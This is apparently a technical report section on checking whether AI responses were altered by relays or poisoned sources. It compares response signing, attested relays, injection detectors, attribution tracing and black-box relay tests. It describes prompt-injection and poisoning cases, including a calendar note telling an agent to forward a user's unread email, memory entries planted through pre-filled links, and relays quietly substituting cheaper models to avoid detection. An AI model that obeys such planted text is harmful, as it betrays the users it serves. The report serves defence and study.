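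AEX also allows intermediaries to make changes if they declare them. Suppose a company's gateway removes phone numbers from responses. The provider signs the hash of the original response, and the gateway signs a receipt linking that hash to the hash of the shortened version. An employee's software can then verify who made the change and under which named policy, without seeing the phone numbers. If a relay changes the response without a valid receipt, the check fails.

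Guan is careful about how little this proves. According to the paper, a valid AEX statement does not show that:

- the response is true
- no hidden prompt, private retrieval or policy text influenced it
- the provider used a particular model or particular hardware
- a declared change was correct, reasonable or as small as possible

A dishonest shop could exploit the last item. It could sign a receipt for adding product descriptions to the customer's query while also adding an instruction to prefer bananas, and every signature would be valid. Showing which model ran requires other evidence, such as the cryptographic proofs that *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes.

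A client can mark the AEX statement as required, and a service that can't supply one should then return an error. But a dishonest relay could delete that mark from the request, so the client still needs to reject any response that lacks an expected signature, as in sign-c.

The client must also decide whose signatures to trust, because anyone can publish a key. A dishonest signer's signature proves only that the signer vouched for the text.

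Guan's prototype took about 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds to verify a response. It ran on one machine with a simulator in place of a model, so these timings show that the protocol can work quickly but don't show how it would perform with real relays and networks.

### Running the relay in protected hardware

sign-c needs the provider's help, as does AEX if it is to show what the model originally returned. Xie and colleagues designed their sealed relay, AEGIS, for providers that offer no signatures.

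AEGIS relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or alter. So that a remote client can check which program is running there, the hardware computes a hash of the loaded program, called a measurement, and signs a document containing it. Checking this document from a distance is called remote attestation. If the measurement matches the one the client expects, this confirms that exactly the expected program is running.

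Only the part of AEGIS that handles messages runs in the protected area. Billing, user accounts and the choice of provider account stay outside, under the operator's control. At the start of a session, a program on the user's machine sends a random number to the protected area, which returns the signed document containing the measurement, the random number and a hash of the connection's certificate. The random number rules out an old document, and the certificate hash shows that the connection ends inside the protected area. The user's program sends the prompt only after all three pass its checks. The relay then forwards the prompt unchanged to one of a few destinations built into the measured program, so the operator can't redirect it.

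This protects the prose as well as the tool calls, and each piece of a streamed response as it arrives. The relay's operator has to install it, though, and a dishonest operator has no reason to. It becomes a defence once clients refuse relays that can't pass the check.

For a small request, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds. The same relay code running as an ordinary program added 3.7, so the protection accounted for 2.0. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds. Large requests were slower, at 52 milliseconds for one megabyte and 183 for four. Median response times with real providers were around a second, so the delay is minor for most text.

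The client still has to trust several parts of the system:

- **The hardware.** AEGIS runs on Amazon's cloud, and the client relies on its isolation and signing keys. Xie and colleagues exclude physical attacks and leaks through shared processor components, which have broken other protected environments.
- **The relay's code.** Attestation identifies a program without showing that the program is honest. Someone has to read the published source code, rebuild it and confirm that the result has the expected measurement.
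- **The checking program on the user's machine.** A faulty or dishonest one could approve any relay.
- **The certificate authorities.** These organisations vouch for the provider's web address, and a compromised one could vouch for an impostor.
- **The provider.** AEGIS delivers what the provider sends, whether or not the provider has tampered with it.

To make the code easier to review, Xie and colleagues kept the protected part to 851 lines. By a broader count it had 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the nearest open alternative, which also transforms messages. They planted ten faults in a small test version and asked two coding agents to find them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither reported a fault in the clean version. This is modest evidence that a review would catch a carefully hidden fault, because there were only ten faults and the system's designers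 planted them all.

The relay's operator can still see the size and timing of the encrypted messages. Earlier work reconstructed text from such patterns, and the operator is unusually well placed to do the same. AEGIS also does not protect a prompt after it reaches the provider. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) reports that the security firm Dragos put fake secrets into about two million prompts, and that attackers then used some of them at three providers.

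In principle, an operator could run a whole application this way. After the unauthorised change of May 2025, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts. Attestation could show that the prompt in use is the published one, if the prompt is part of the measured program. The shop would be harder to attest. Its database changes constantly, so the measurement would have to leave the data out, and customers would have to trust whatever the database contained. Its software also has to rewrite messages to do its job, so a reviewer would have far more to understand than with a relay that copies text unchanged.

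### Comparing the designs

Another design needs no changes by the provider or the relay's operator. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes Web Proofs, in which an independent notary takes part in the encrypted connection between a client and a server without being able to read the traffic. Afterwards the notary signs a record of the session, and the client can show selected parts of it to someone else as evidence that they came from that server. An honest shop with a direct connection could use this to prove to a customer which response the provider sent.

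| Design | What it binds | Who must cooperate | Manipulation that stays invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption of each connection | Text on its way between two neighbouring computers | Nobody beyond the two computers | Any change made by the relay |
| sign-c | Tool calls and the reason for stopping, tied to the request | Provider and client | Changed prose |
| AEX | The complete response, chosen parts of the request and declared changes | Provider or another trusted signer, any intermediary that makes changes, and client | Hidden prompts, substitute models and unfair changes with a valid receipt |
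| AEGIS | Every byte that the relay carries in either direction | Relay's operator and client | Tampering by the provider, or by relay code that reviewers wrongly approved |
| Web Proofs | Disclosed parts of a session with a named server | Client and notary | Anything in the parts the client withholds |

For a coding agent behind a relay, sign-c gives adequate protection with the least overhead if the provider supports it, because the damage comes from the fields the agent executes. AEGIS or AEX is a better choice when people act on the prose itself, such as a recommendation or medical advice.

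### Do providers sign their responses?

As of early December 2026, no major model provider appears to sign the content of its responses in a form that clients can verify. *Sign your outputs* (2026), a March blog post, stated that none did. In August, *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026), a proposal for an internet standard, said that served responses still carried no verifiable statement of what produced them.

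Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, comes closest to signing its responses. Its *Verify Request Signature* explains that a client can send a random number with a request and get back a signature over that number, the time and the name of the requested model. Anyone who has these values and the signature can ask Moonshot to confirm them. A valid signature shows that Moonshot accepted a request for that model, which makes it harder for a relay between the client and Moonshot to use a cheaper model unnoticed. But the signature covers neither the prompt nor the response, so a relay could deliver a valid signature with altered text. Old signatures also remain valid, so clients have to reject repeats themselves.

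A smaller service does sign the content. EigenLabs' *Verify Signature* describes a signature over the model's name, the prompt and the output, joined without separators, so the signature doesn't show where the prompt ends and the output begins. A client who knows the prompt can find the boundary, but a third party could mistake part of the prompt for output, or part of the output for the prompt.

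Anthropic's API returns a field called "signature". AWS's *Thinking encryption* explains that this field lets the API confirm that Claude wrote the reasoning a client sends back. On recent models, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API also checks that the earlier messages are unchanged, which makes it harder for outsiders to extract the reasoning and train other models on it. Both checks protect the provider, but they don't tell a client whether a relay has altered the answer, so the signature doesn't prove to the client that a response is genuine.

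A watermark isn't a substitute either. According to the United Nations University, Anthropic now marks the output of models launched since 2 August 2026, including through its API. Such a mark can indicate that an AI wrote a text, but a relay could ask the same model for a biased response, and that response would carry a genuine mark.

*Sign your outputs* argues that providers don't sign responses for commercial reasons. A customer could pass a signed legal analysis to a hundred other people, who would then not need to pay for their own. In *Feature request*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone objected that a provider would have to protect a secret key across thousands of servers, some run by other companies. The developer who had asked for signatures replied that a separate, better guarded service could sign responses after the model produced them. Neither explanation comes from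 a provider, so the real reason is unclear. It is probably not computing time, since signing took about 2 milliseconds in the sign-c tests.

### Where the check has to run

As with Shield, the customer's software has to be outside the shop's control. The shop could display a green "Verified response" tick on its own page without checking anything. It could also verify the provider's signature on R_L and then show the customer an edited R_A beneath the tick.

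The customer's browser or a separate app could run the check, as long as it gets the provider's public key from a source other than the shop. The checking software must also display the verified text itself or compare it with the text on the page. Otherwise the customer could see a genuine confirmation of one message while reading another.

The developer in the OpenAI thread suggested a simpler arrangement, in which the provider hosts a read-only page showing the exact response. A customer who opened that page on the provider's website would bypass the shop's screen. They would still have to check the web address, because the shop could build a fake page. Few people are likely to do this when buying a banana, but a journalist or consumer group investigating the shop might.

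Coding agents avoid most of this difficulty when they run on the developer's own machine, where the developer can install the shim and see its warnings directly. But a relay that distributes both the agent and the shim could supply a shim that approves everything, so *Rewriting the Response Path* requires a signed copy of the shim from an independent source.

A biased response will pass even a check in the right place if the bias was already in the prompt. When the shop's system prompt contains an instruction to prefer bananas, the provider's signature on the resulting R_L is still valid. The customer's software would need P_A to discover the instruction, but operators often keep their system prompts private. An AEX receipt contains only a hash of the prompt, which hides the wording but commits the shop to it. The shop could show P_A to an auditor in confidence, and the auditor could use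 the hash to confirm that the shop had used that prompt.

If an outsider has planted praise for bananas in an honest shop's database, all the signatures will be valid and the auditor will find no dishonest instruction. P_A will contain the planted sentence, but the sentence will look like any other product description unless someone asks where it came from.

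## How can an honest operator find poisoned sources?

An honest operator can screen text as it arrives, rerun a query without part of its input, or trace a bad response back to the sources behind it. Screening and the most accurate kind of rerunning both look for planted instructions, so they tend to miss planted falsehoods. Tracing works on falsehoods too, but it can't start until someone notices a bad response.

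Signatures don't help here because nobody has altered a message. The operator is still best placed to find the cause because it sees every retrieved passage. It can look up who supplied each passage, run the query again without that passage, and search the rest of the database for similar text.

### Screening incoming text for instructions

The check that needs the fewest resources is a small classifier that reads each document or tool output before it enters the prompt. If the classifier flags the text, the application drops it or stops and asks a person.

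*Passing the Test You Trained On* compares fifteen of these detectors on the benchmarks AgentDojo, τ-bench and BIPIA. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and its planted instructions sat in product names, which a marketplace seller could write. BIPIA hides instructions in emails, tables and answers to coding questions. To obtain agent data that was certain to be unpoisoned, the study ran the correct tool calls for each AgentDojo and τ-bench task without any model. It then planted the instructions, repeated the calls and labelled every output that had changed as poisoned.

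The table shows five of the detectors. It gives each detector's false-alarm rate at its normal setting and its detection rate at a setting that wrongly flags 1% of honest text.

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
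| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

A good score on one benchmark does not reliably predict a good score on another. PIGuard did best on BIPIA, but its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The training data also included 53 of the 62 instructions used in τ-bench, though only as short prompts, and this didn't help. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an instruction it was trained on and 55.8% of those containing one it wasn't. Horizon-Labs was trained on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions, though none of those instructions appear in the benchmarks. The form of the training text seems to be what matters, and it should match the form of the text the detector will screen.

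False alarms add up over a task because most tasks need several tool outputs. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of honest AgentDojo outputs, which would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. It gave its highest possible score to the harmless message "Password updated." *PIDS-Bench* also found that the most specialised injection detectors flagged the most harmless text, and attributes this to their specialised training. Horizon-Labs is a counterexample, at least on tool outputs. It raised no false alarms on 339 AgentDojo outputs, but with a sample that small, its actual rate there could be almost 1%.

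A detector can also use a model's internal state. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the list of numbers that a middle layer of the model computes for the last word of the prompt. It trains a simple linear classifier on 20,000 of these lists, half from clean prompts and half from prompts with a planted task. Across five datasets and eight kinds of attack, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.4% of clean prompts on average and missed at most 0.7% of the planted tasks in any dataset. The check took 0.03 seconds with a separate small model. An operator who runs the application's own model can reuse the numbers it has already computed, so the check adds only 0.0001 seconds.

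None of the eleven other detectors in the comparison did as well on both kinds of error. Still, if one prompt in 1,000 contained a planted task, only about a fifth of this detector's alarms would be correct. The training and test prompts had much the same form, an ordinary task with a second one inserted into its data, so the results may not carry over to an agent's tool outputs. Detection rates generally fall when attackers know the detector and adapt to it, so rates measured on fixed attacks are best read as upper limits.

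A larger gap is that the planted texts in all these tests were instructions. In the search experiment by Chen, Ren and colleagues, hidden instructions almost never worked, while fabricated pages that cited one another often did. A detector that looks for commands will miss a false product review that contains none, so it protects an operator mainly against the kind of planted text that current models already resist.

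### Leaving out one passage at a time

An operator can test how a passage affects the response, whatever the passage's wording, by rerunning the query without it. Suppose the shop retrieves ten passages to answer the question about the banana and the pear, and the chatbot recommends the banana. The operator runs the query once with all ten passages and then ten more times, leaving out a different passage each time, for a total of eleven model runs.

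| Passages supplied | Result if only passage 7 is poisoned | Result if passages 7 and 9 are both poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | Banana | Banana |
| All but one of 1–6 (six runs) | Banana each time | Banana each time |
| All but 7 | No preference | Banana |
| All but one of 8–10 (three runs) | Banana each time | Banana each time |
| All but 7 and 9 (an extra run) | No preference | No preference |

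If only passage 7 is poisoned, the recommendation disappears only in the run that omits it, which identifies that passage. If passage 9 contains the same poison, either passage is enough to produce the recommendation, so leaving out only one of them changes nothing. The application then recommends the banana in all eleven runs, and the operator wrongly clears every source.

Leaving out passages 7 and 9 together makes the recommendation disappear, but the operator doesn't know which pair to try, and ten passages form 45 pairs. The operator can instead start with no passages, add them one at a time, and take out any that brings the recommendation back. Passages 1 to 6 stay, 7 comes out, 8 stays, 9 comes out and 10 stays. This takes twelve runs, including the original run and the empty one, which is only one more than before. It works for any number of identical copies.

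It works less well if passages persuade the model only in combination, like the fabricated pages that cited one another. Passage 7 would then look harmless when the operator added it, and only 9 would come out. *TracLLM* (2025) deals with this dependence by using Shapley values, which average over the orders in which passages could be added:

φ_i = average over all orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of passages that come before passage i, and v is the probability that the model gives the suspect response when it sees that set. If either of two identical poisoned passages is enough to produce the response, whichever comes first accounts for the whole increase in v. Each comes first in half the orders, so each scores ½, and the honest passages score 0. If the model needs both passages, the one that comes second accounts for the increase, and the scores are the same. Ten passages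 have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so an operator could try only a sample. *TracLLM* reports finding 89% of the texts that one well-known poisoning attack had planted among the sources for a set of factual questions.

Any of these tests can give a false result by chance. If the recommendation disappears at random in 5% of runs, at least one of ten removals will seem to matter about 40% of the time, so the operator should repeat any run that changes the result. Even a real effect doesn't prove poisoning, because an honest note that pears are bruised this week could change the recommendation just as a planted one could. The test narrows ten passages to one or two, and someone then has to check whether they are true and where they came from.

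### Rerunning an agent before it acts

For agents, the test compares next actions. In one version, the application reruns the agent without the user's request. If the agent still proposes the same action, that action probably comes from the documents.

In *AgentSentry*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared their check with three earlier ones. MELON reruns the agent with the user's request masked and looks for matching actions. CausalArmor removes sections of outside text to see which drive the agent's behaviour. AttriGuard tests each proposed tool call by rerunning the agent with any instructions in the outside text weakened.

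AgentSentry combines both ideas. It first replaces the user's request with a fixed question that asks whether the tool outputs contain instructions to the agent and, if so, what the exact words are. It then restores the user's request, removes those words from the tool outputs and reruns the agent. If the agent no longer attempts the action it was about to take, the removed text caused that action. None of the replayed tool calls takes effect.

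In one test, a user asked for a lunch appointment, and a note planted in the calendar contained an instruction to forward the user's unread email to a stranger. When the note was removed, the agent still proposed its first two actions, looking up a contact and creating the event, but no longer proposed the third, reading the unread email. AgentSentry blocked that third action and let the agent finish without the note.

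The comparison used 949 attacks and 97 honest tasks from AgentDojo on each of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max. The ranges cover all three models.

| Check | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed safely under attack | Honest tasks wrongly interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26–39% | 40–58% | 0% |
| CausalArmor | 12–13% | 48–56% | 45–66% |
| AttriGuard | 2–7% | 68–75% | 21–26% |
| MELON | 1–2% | 28–41% | 14–24% |
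| AgentSentry | 0% | 72–82% | 2–5% |

AgentSentry's designers ran the rival checks themselves, and all three models tested are old. With only 97 honest tasks per model, a measured false-alarm rate of 2% could also reflect a true rate of 7%. Still, the gap between AgentSentry and the other checks is large. Part of its advantage comes from removing only the offending text after an alarm instead of stopping the task. On 560 office tasks, the agent safely completed 92% when AgentSentry removed the text and 55% when it stopped the task.

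On honest tasks with Qwen3-Max, the check raised the average number of model calls from 4.5 to 8.0 and the time from 17 to 38 seconds. That delay is easier to justify before a payment than before a product comparison.

The check also missed some attacks in which the planted text gave a false but plausible fact, such as the wrong recipient for a message, because there was no instruction to cut out. In the shop example, it would probably miss a glowing description of bananas for the same reason.

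### Working back from a bad response

Tracing starts when a user or a monitor reports a bad response. The operator traces only reported responses, so they can spend more effort on each case than they could when screening. But tracing requires a stored record of what went into the prompt.

Examining only the passages that the model saw can miss some of the poison. If the shop retrieves five passages per question and an attacker has planted eight, three remain just below the cut-off and move up once the operator deletes the others. RAGOrigin, a tracing system described in *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), therefore also checks lower-ranked passages. It ranks the whole database by similarity to the question, gives the model five texts at a time, and stops once half of these batches have failed to reproduce the bad response.

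RAGOrigin then gives each text u in those batches a responsibility score:

RS(u) = (ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)) / 3

ES is the text's similarity to the question, SC is how well a small model can predict the question after reading the text, and GC is how probable the text makes the bad response. RAGOrigin puts all three scores on a common scale, uses a clustering program to split them into two groups, and labels the higher group as poisoned. A planted text must be similar to the question to be retrieved and must influence the response to work, so it is hard to disguise on every measure.

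The main tests of RAGOrigin covered nine kinds of attack on five question-answering datasets, with databases of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the clean texts it examined and missed fewer than 1% of the poisoned ones. The attacks succeeded 69% to 100% of the time before the researchers deleted the flagged texts, and at most 1% of the time afterwards. An earlier tracing system, which used a language model to identify poisoned texts, missed more than half of those planted by four of the attacks because instructions in the texts misled the model.

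RAGOrigin took about two seconds per case on eight graphics processors. If all five poisoned texts are in the first batch, it runs the application's model twice, compares responses twice and makes about twenty quick scoring passes with a small model.

The researchers tested RAGOrigin only on responses that an attack had caused, such as one naming Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI. The clustering always produces two groups, so it could also flag harmless texts as poisoned when the model has made a mistake. The operator therefore has to establish separately that poisoning caused the response. A wrong name is also much easier to notice than a biased recommendation. Most of the bookshop's customers reported no bias, and tracing can't begin without a report.

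Other methods use different clues. *AttnTrace* (2025) uses attention weights, which indicate how strongly the model draws on each earlier word as it writes, so it requires access to the model's internals. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for influential words that recur across the retrieved documents, then confirms that those words affect the answer. It therefore uses repeated poison, which defeats the leave-one-out test, as a clue. But honest sources that agree also repeat the same answer, so repetition alone is weak evidence.

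After finding the passage, the operator may want to keep most of it. A supplier's description could contain a correct price, correct storage advice and one planted sentence. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) hides short stretches of text within the retrieved passages and reruns the query to find the exact words the bad response depends on. The operator can then delete only the planted sentence.

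### When the cause is weeks old

A poisoned memory entry can affect many later conversations, whereas a poisoned document matters only when the application retrieves it. Microsoft's report on planted recommendations gives an invented example. A finance chief clicks a button that offers to summarise a blog post, and a hidden instruction stores a cloud provider in the assistant's memory as the best choice. Weeks later, the finance chief asks the assistant to compare cloud providers, receives a strong recommendation for that provider and signs a contract worth millions. By then the instruction is gone from the conversation. Only a short stored sentence remains, and it looks like one of the user's own preferences.

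Research on defences has not caught up with the delay that can separate planting an attack from activating it. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 sources on attacks against agents and points out that the two steps can happen at different times and in different components. The review found 660 claims that a particular safeguard works against a particular attack, but found direct tests of only 278 of them.

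One of the few relevant experiments shows that delay makes detection harder. Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry on 96 tasks in which the planted text took effect late, passed through memory or was spread over several sources. Eleven of these attacks succeeded, while none of the 949 ordinary attacks did. AgentSentry also wrongly intervened in 9 of 96 matching honest tasks. Protection weakened as the number of items between the planted text and its effect grew from 3 to 24. Even the longest test was a single task, with a delay much shorter than several weeks.

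The best time to catch a bad entry is probably just before the assistant stores it, because the application can still check whether the user typed the request or a link filled it in. It could then ask the user to confirm anything that came from a link. Later, the operator can test stored entries in the same way as retrieved passages, by removing them one at a time and rerunning a suspect query.

### What Microsoft found in email traffic

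Microsoft found 50 promotional requests by reviewing links in email that open an AI assistant with a request already filled in. The 31 companies behind them worked in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Every request contained a phrase such as "remember" or "in future conversations", and the most aggressive ones were written to make the assistant store whole passages of advertising. Freely available tools create these links, which helps explain why so many unrelated companies used the same method.

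The figure of 50 counts different wordings. It doesn't show how many people received the links, how many clicked or how many assistants stored the entry. It also leaves out web page buttons if their links never appeared in the email that Microsoft reviewed. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier, because protections had changed.

Microsoft also published searches that a company's security team can use to find such links in the company's email, chat messages and click records. The searches match words such as "remember", "trusted" and "cite", so they are easy to run but would miss a request that avoided those words. They also cover at most the last 30 days, so they would not show a click from two months ago, even though the entry it created could still be shaping responses.

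The memory entry is easier to find. Most assistants let users view and delete stored memories, and Microsoft recommends doing so regularly. The assistant's operator could also compare entries across accounts. Users rarely express a preference in identical words, so the same sentence about a company in hundreds of accounts would point to a common source, even if no user remembered clicking anything.

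## Can outside tests reveal a service that alters responses?

Outside tests can reveal that a service's responses differ from a trusted reference, but they seldom show why. A service that detects a test can pass it by returning unaltered responses during the test. Unlike an operator tracing a poisoned source, a tester doesn't need the service's records, so customers, consumer groups and researchers can run these tests.

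The usual method is black-box comparison. The tester sends the same questions to the suspect service and to a reference, then tests statistically whether the responses differ by more than chance would explain. Relays are the easiest services to test this way because the provider's official API shows what an honest relay should deliver. A shop's chatbot has no such reference, since only the shop knows the chatbot's instructions and product data. Most of the evidence therefore concerns relays, and most of it is about substituted models rather than hidden preferences.

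### Twenty relays compared with the official models

For *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays in October 2026. The relays offered OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price, nine charged about the same and one charged more.

The team needed questions that the advertised model would answer correctly and a cheaper one would miss. For each model, they kept 25 of 96 candidate questions that the model usually got right and that at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. Each relay and the official API answered every question five times, which gave up to 125 answers on each side of the comparison.

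At one low-price relay, 88 of the 125 answers from "Claude Opus 5" were correct, compared with 124 of 125 from the official API. If wrong answers were equally likely from both, the probability of a gap at least this large would be less than one in a billion by Fisher's exact test.

That figure overstates the certainty because the five answers to a question aren't independent. A model that misses a question once tends to miss it again. When the team resampled whole questions instead of single answers, the 95% interval for the gap of 29 percentage points was 13 to 46 points, still well above zero.

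Wu and colleagues flagged a relay if the test's p-value, adjusted for the number of comparisons, was below 0.05, or if it was below 0.15 and the gap was at least 20 points. They labeled a gap "confirmed" if it was more than 20 points and the adjusted p-value was below 0.05. The label refers only to the size of the difference, and nobody confirmed that a relay had substituted a model.

By this rule, seven of the ten low-price relays and two of the other ten differed from the official API on at least one model. If price made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The relays also weren't a random sample, and the team had enlarged the sample after a pilot of low-price relays, so this is only weak evidence that cheaper relays differ more often.

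A comparison within companies supports the same conclusion. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven platforms that sell the same models at a low and a higher price. Claude Opus 4.6 differed from its reference on five of the low-price tiers and one of the higher-price tiers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed on two low-price tiers and one higher-price tier.

The gaps that Wu and colleagues flagged ranged from 6 to 59 points. The smallest may be noise, because the official API's own score for Astra varied between 95% and 99% across collections.

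They repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 of the 36 combinations of relay and model. Nine combinations stayed flagged and 19 unflagged. The other seven changed status, with five losing their flag and two gaining one. Three of the five lost flags were based on gaps of less than nine points. The other two were based on gaps of 18 and 24 points for Astra, and those gaps almost disappeared in the repeat test.

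One relay that charged the official price went from slightly better than the official Astra to 25 points worse. When asked the same question about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes replied that the prize had not yet been awarded. The relay could have been sending part of its traffic to an older model. However, the team ran no dedicated retest of the official API against itself, so it is unclear how many flags would change even if every relay stayed the same.

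### Why a flag doesn't prove manipulation

Added instructions can change a model's score as much as swapping in a different model can. In an early pilot by Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 got 20 of 40 questions right, but only 6 when told to refuse explicitly if it didn't know the answer. One of the flagged relays wraps requests in text meant for a coding assistant, which could have lowered its score similarly. The team flagged another only because they counted refusals as wrong answers.

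Ordinary instructions and settings can also trigger a test. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick one item from a short list, such as a letter, a number or a colour. Models pick some items more often than others, so the frequencies of their choices work as a fingerprint. With five such questions asked 50 times each, the test distinguished 16 models very well. The team then changed only a model's instructions or settings. When DeepSeek's Flash model was given an instruction such as "answer in lower case", the test flagged it in at least 99 of 100 audits.

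Other text-based tests have the same weakness. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added system prompts to models without replacing the models, and two established tests wrongly reported a substitution in 67% and 53% of cases. An earlier audit had used the first test to flag 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, but some of those 11 may only have added a prompt.

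Wang and colleagues propose testing a model's choice of tools instead. They offer it several tools that do the same job, such as calendars from different companies, and record which one it calls. An added prompt seldom changes that choice, and the false-alarm rate was 7%. The test still distinguished all 630 pairs of different models.

Fang and colleagues ask about obscure facts, such as the boiling point of a little-known chemical. They keep questions that the reference model always answers the same way, even if wrongly, because other models are less likely to make the same mistake. In 30 trials with honest services under varied prompts and settings, their test raised no false alarms, while four rival tests raised between 6 and 29. However, Fang and colleagues ran the rival tests themselves, and zero false alarms in 30 trials is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of almost 10%. In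 the field, their test flagged 12 of 42 model offerings on eleven relay platforms, ten of them Claude models.

A test that ignores added prompts is better at detecting substituted models but worse at detecting manipulation. An insider who wants to promote bananas can add an instruction without changing the model. The model would still report the same boiling points and choose the same calendar tool, so the service would pass both tests.

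To find a hidden preference, a tester has to ask about something that a manipulator would want to influence. In a hypothetical test, the official model recommends the banana in 10 of 50 trials, and a relay given the same request recommends it in 30 of 50. If the underlying rates were the same, Fisher's test would give a probability of about one in 10,000 for a difference at least this large. None of these relay studies included such questions. Their flags are therefore evidence about which model or settings a customer gets, but little evidence of whether anyone is steering the customer's decisions.

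The official answers used for comparison can also change. Fang and colleagues retested 11 official services after almost six months, and ten still matched their original answers. The answers from the eleventh, GLM-5, differed from its earlier ones 16.5% of the time, up from 4.2%. A tester using the old answers might have accused an honest relay of altering responses, which is why Wu and colleagues collected new official answers for each round.

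### What comparisons miss when a relay substitutes only some responses

Wu and colleagues mixed official answers with answers from cheaper models to measure what their test would miss. The table shows how often the test flagged the mixture in 1,000 simulations for each combination.

| Advertised model | Substitute | 10% replaced | 25% replaced | 50% replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
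| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | GLM-4.5-Flash | 94.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Luna | 2.1% | 54.2% | 99.5% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GLM-4.5-Flash | 53.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0.0% | 4.0% | 77.7% | 100% |

A weak substitute for Opus is easy to detect even at a 10% substitution rate, because it adds about a dozen wrong answers to a set that would otherwise contain about one. The official Astra answers used for comparison already contained four mistakes, so a dozen more are harder to detect.

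GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same company as Astra, is much harder to detect. A relay could use Luna to answer a quarter of Astra requests and avoid being flagged 96% of the time. Luna's training data extend to a later date than Astra's, so questions about recent events don't tell the two apart.

Real detection rates are probably lower than these. The simulations used questions chosen because these substitutes had failed them, and reused the failed answers. A relay could use a different model that answers the questions correctly.

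A test that examines each response's wording can detect partial substitution better. *API-TAIL* scores how surprising each response would be if the advertised model had written it. Changing the settings can alter how surprising responses are in general, but a substitute writes individual responses that are unusual for the advertised model at any setting. With 200 requests, the test detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. The tester must run a copy of the advertised model to compute the scores, so the test can't be used for models such as Astra and Opus.

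### Injected text, disabled tools and extra tokens

Some alterations would show up in a single response. Wu and colleagues sent the relays harmless requests for code and setup instructions, then screened the responses for suspicious commands, unfamiliar web addresses and package names that closely resemble well-known ones. The screen flagged 91 relay responses, but two of the researchers judged all of them harmless, so the team confirmed no injected content in 3,332 responses over the two rounds.

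Zero cases still leave room for a low rate. If relays inject something into a fraction p of responses, the chance of seeing no case in 3,332 independent responses is (1 − p)^3332. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3332) ≈ 0.0009, or 0.09%

This limit holds only if the screen catches every injection. If it caught only half, the limit would double to 0.18%. The responses must also be independent, which is doubtful because a dishonest relay may inject text into many of its responses and an honest one into none. In that case, the first round was closer to a sample of 19 relays than to a sample of 1,686 separate responses.

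The small sample helps reconcile this result with Liu and colleagues' survey of 428 relays, in which about 2% injected malicious tool calls. If 2% of all relays inject them, a random sample of 19 would contain none that do about two thirds of the time.

Checking for unexpected tool calls requires no reference model. Wu and colleagues declared a harmless dummy tool in their Claude requests and told the service not to call any tools. In the first round, four relays returned calls to it anyway, and 24 of the calls came from a single relay. A fifth relay returned two calls to a web search tool that the request did not mention. The official APIs returned no tool calls, and the relays returned none in the second round.

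A call to a tool that the request didn't allow breaks an explicit instruction, so it is clearer evidence of a fault than a lower score. It still doesn't identify the cause, because the relay might have changed the request, mistranslated it between formats or forwarded it to a model that ignored the setting. The client can prevent any harm by refusing to run the tool.

A relay's reported input token count can suggest that hidden text was added to a request. For one short question, the official Astra API counted 36 input tokens, while two relays reported 4,416. Of these, 4,224 were cached, meaning the provider had already processed the same text for an earlier request. A long system prompt added to every request would produce a repeated block of this kind. Five relays reported between about 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests.

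The relay may instead have changed its accounting, since it controls the figures it reports. At the six relays where Wu and colleagues could read account balances, the charges matched the reported tokens to the cent. One of those six was also among the five relays with large surpluses, so its customers were paying for the extra tokens whether or not any extra text existed.

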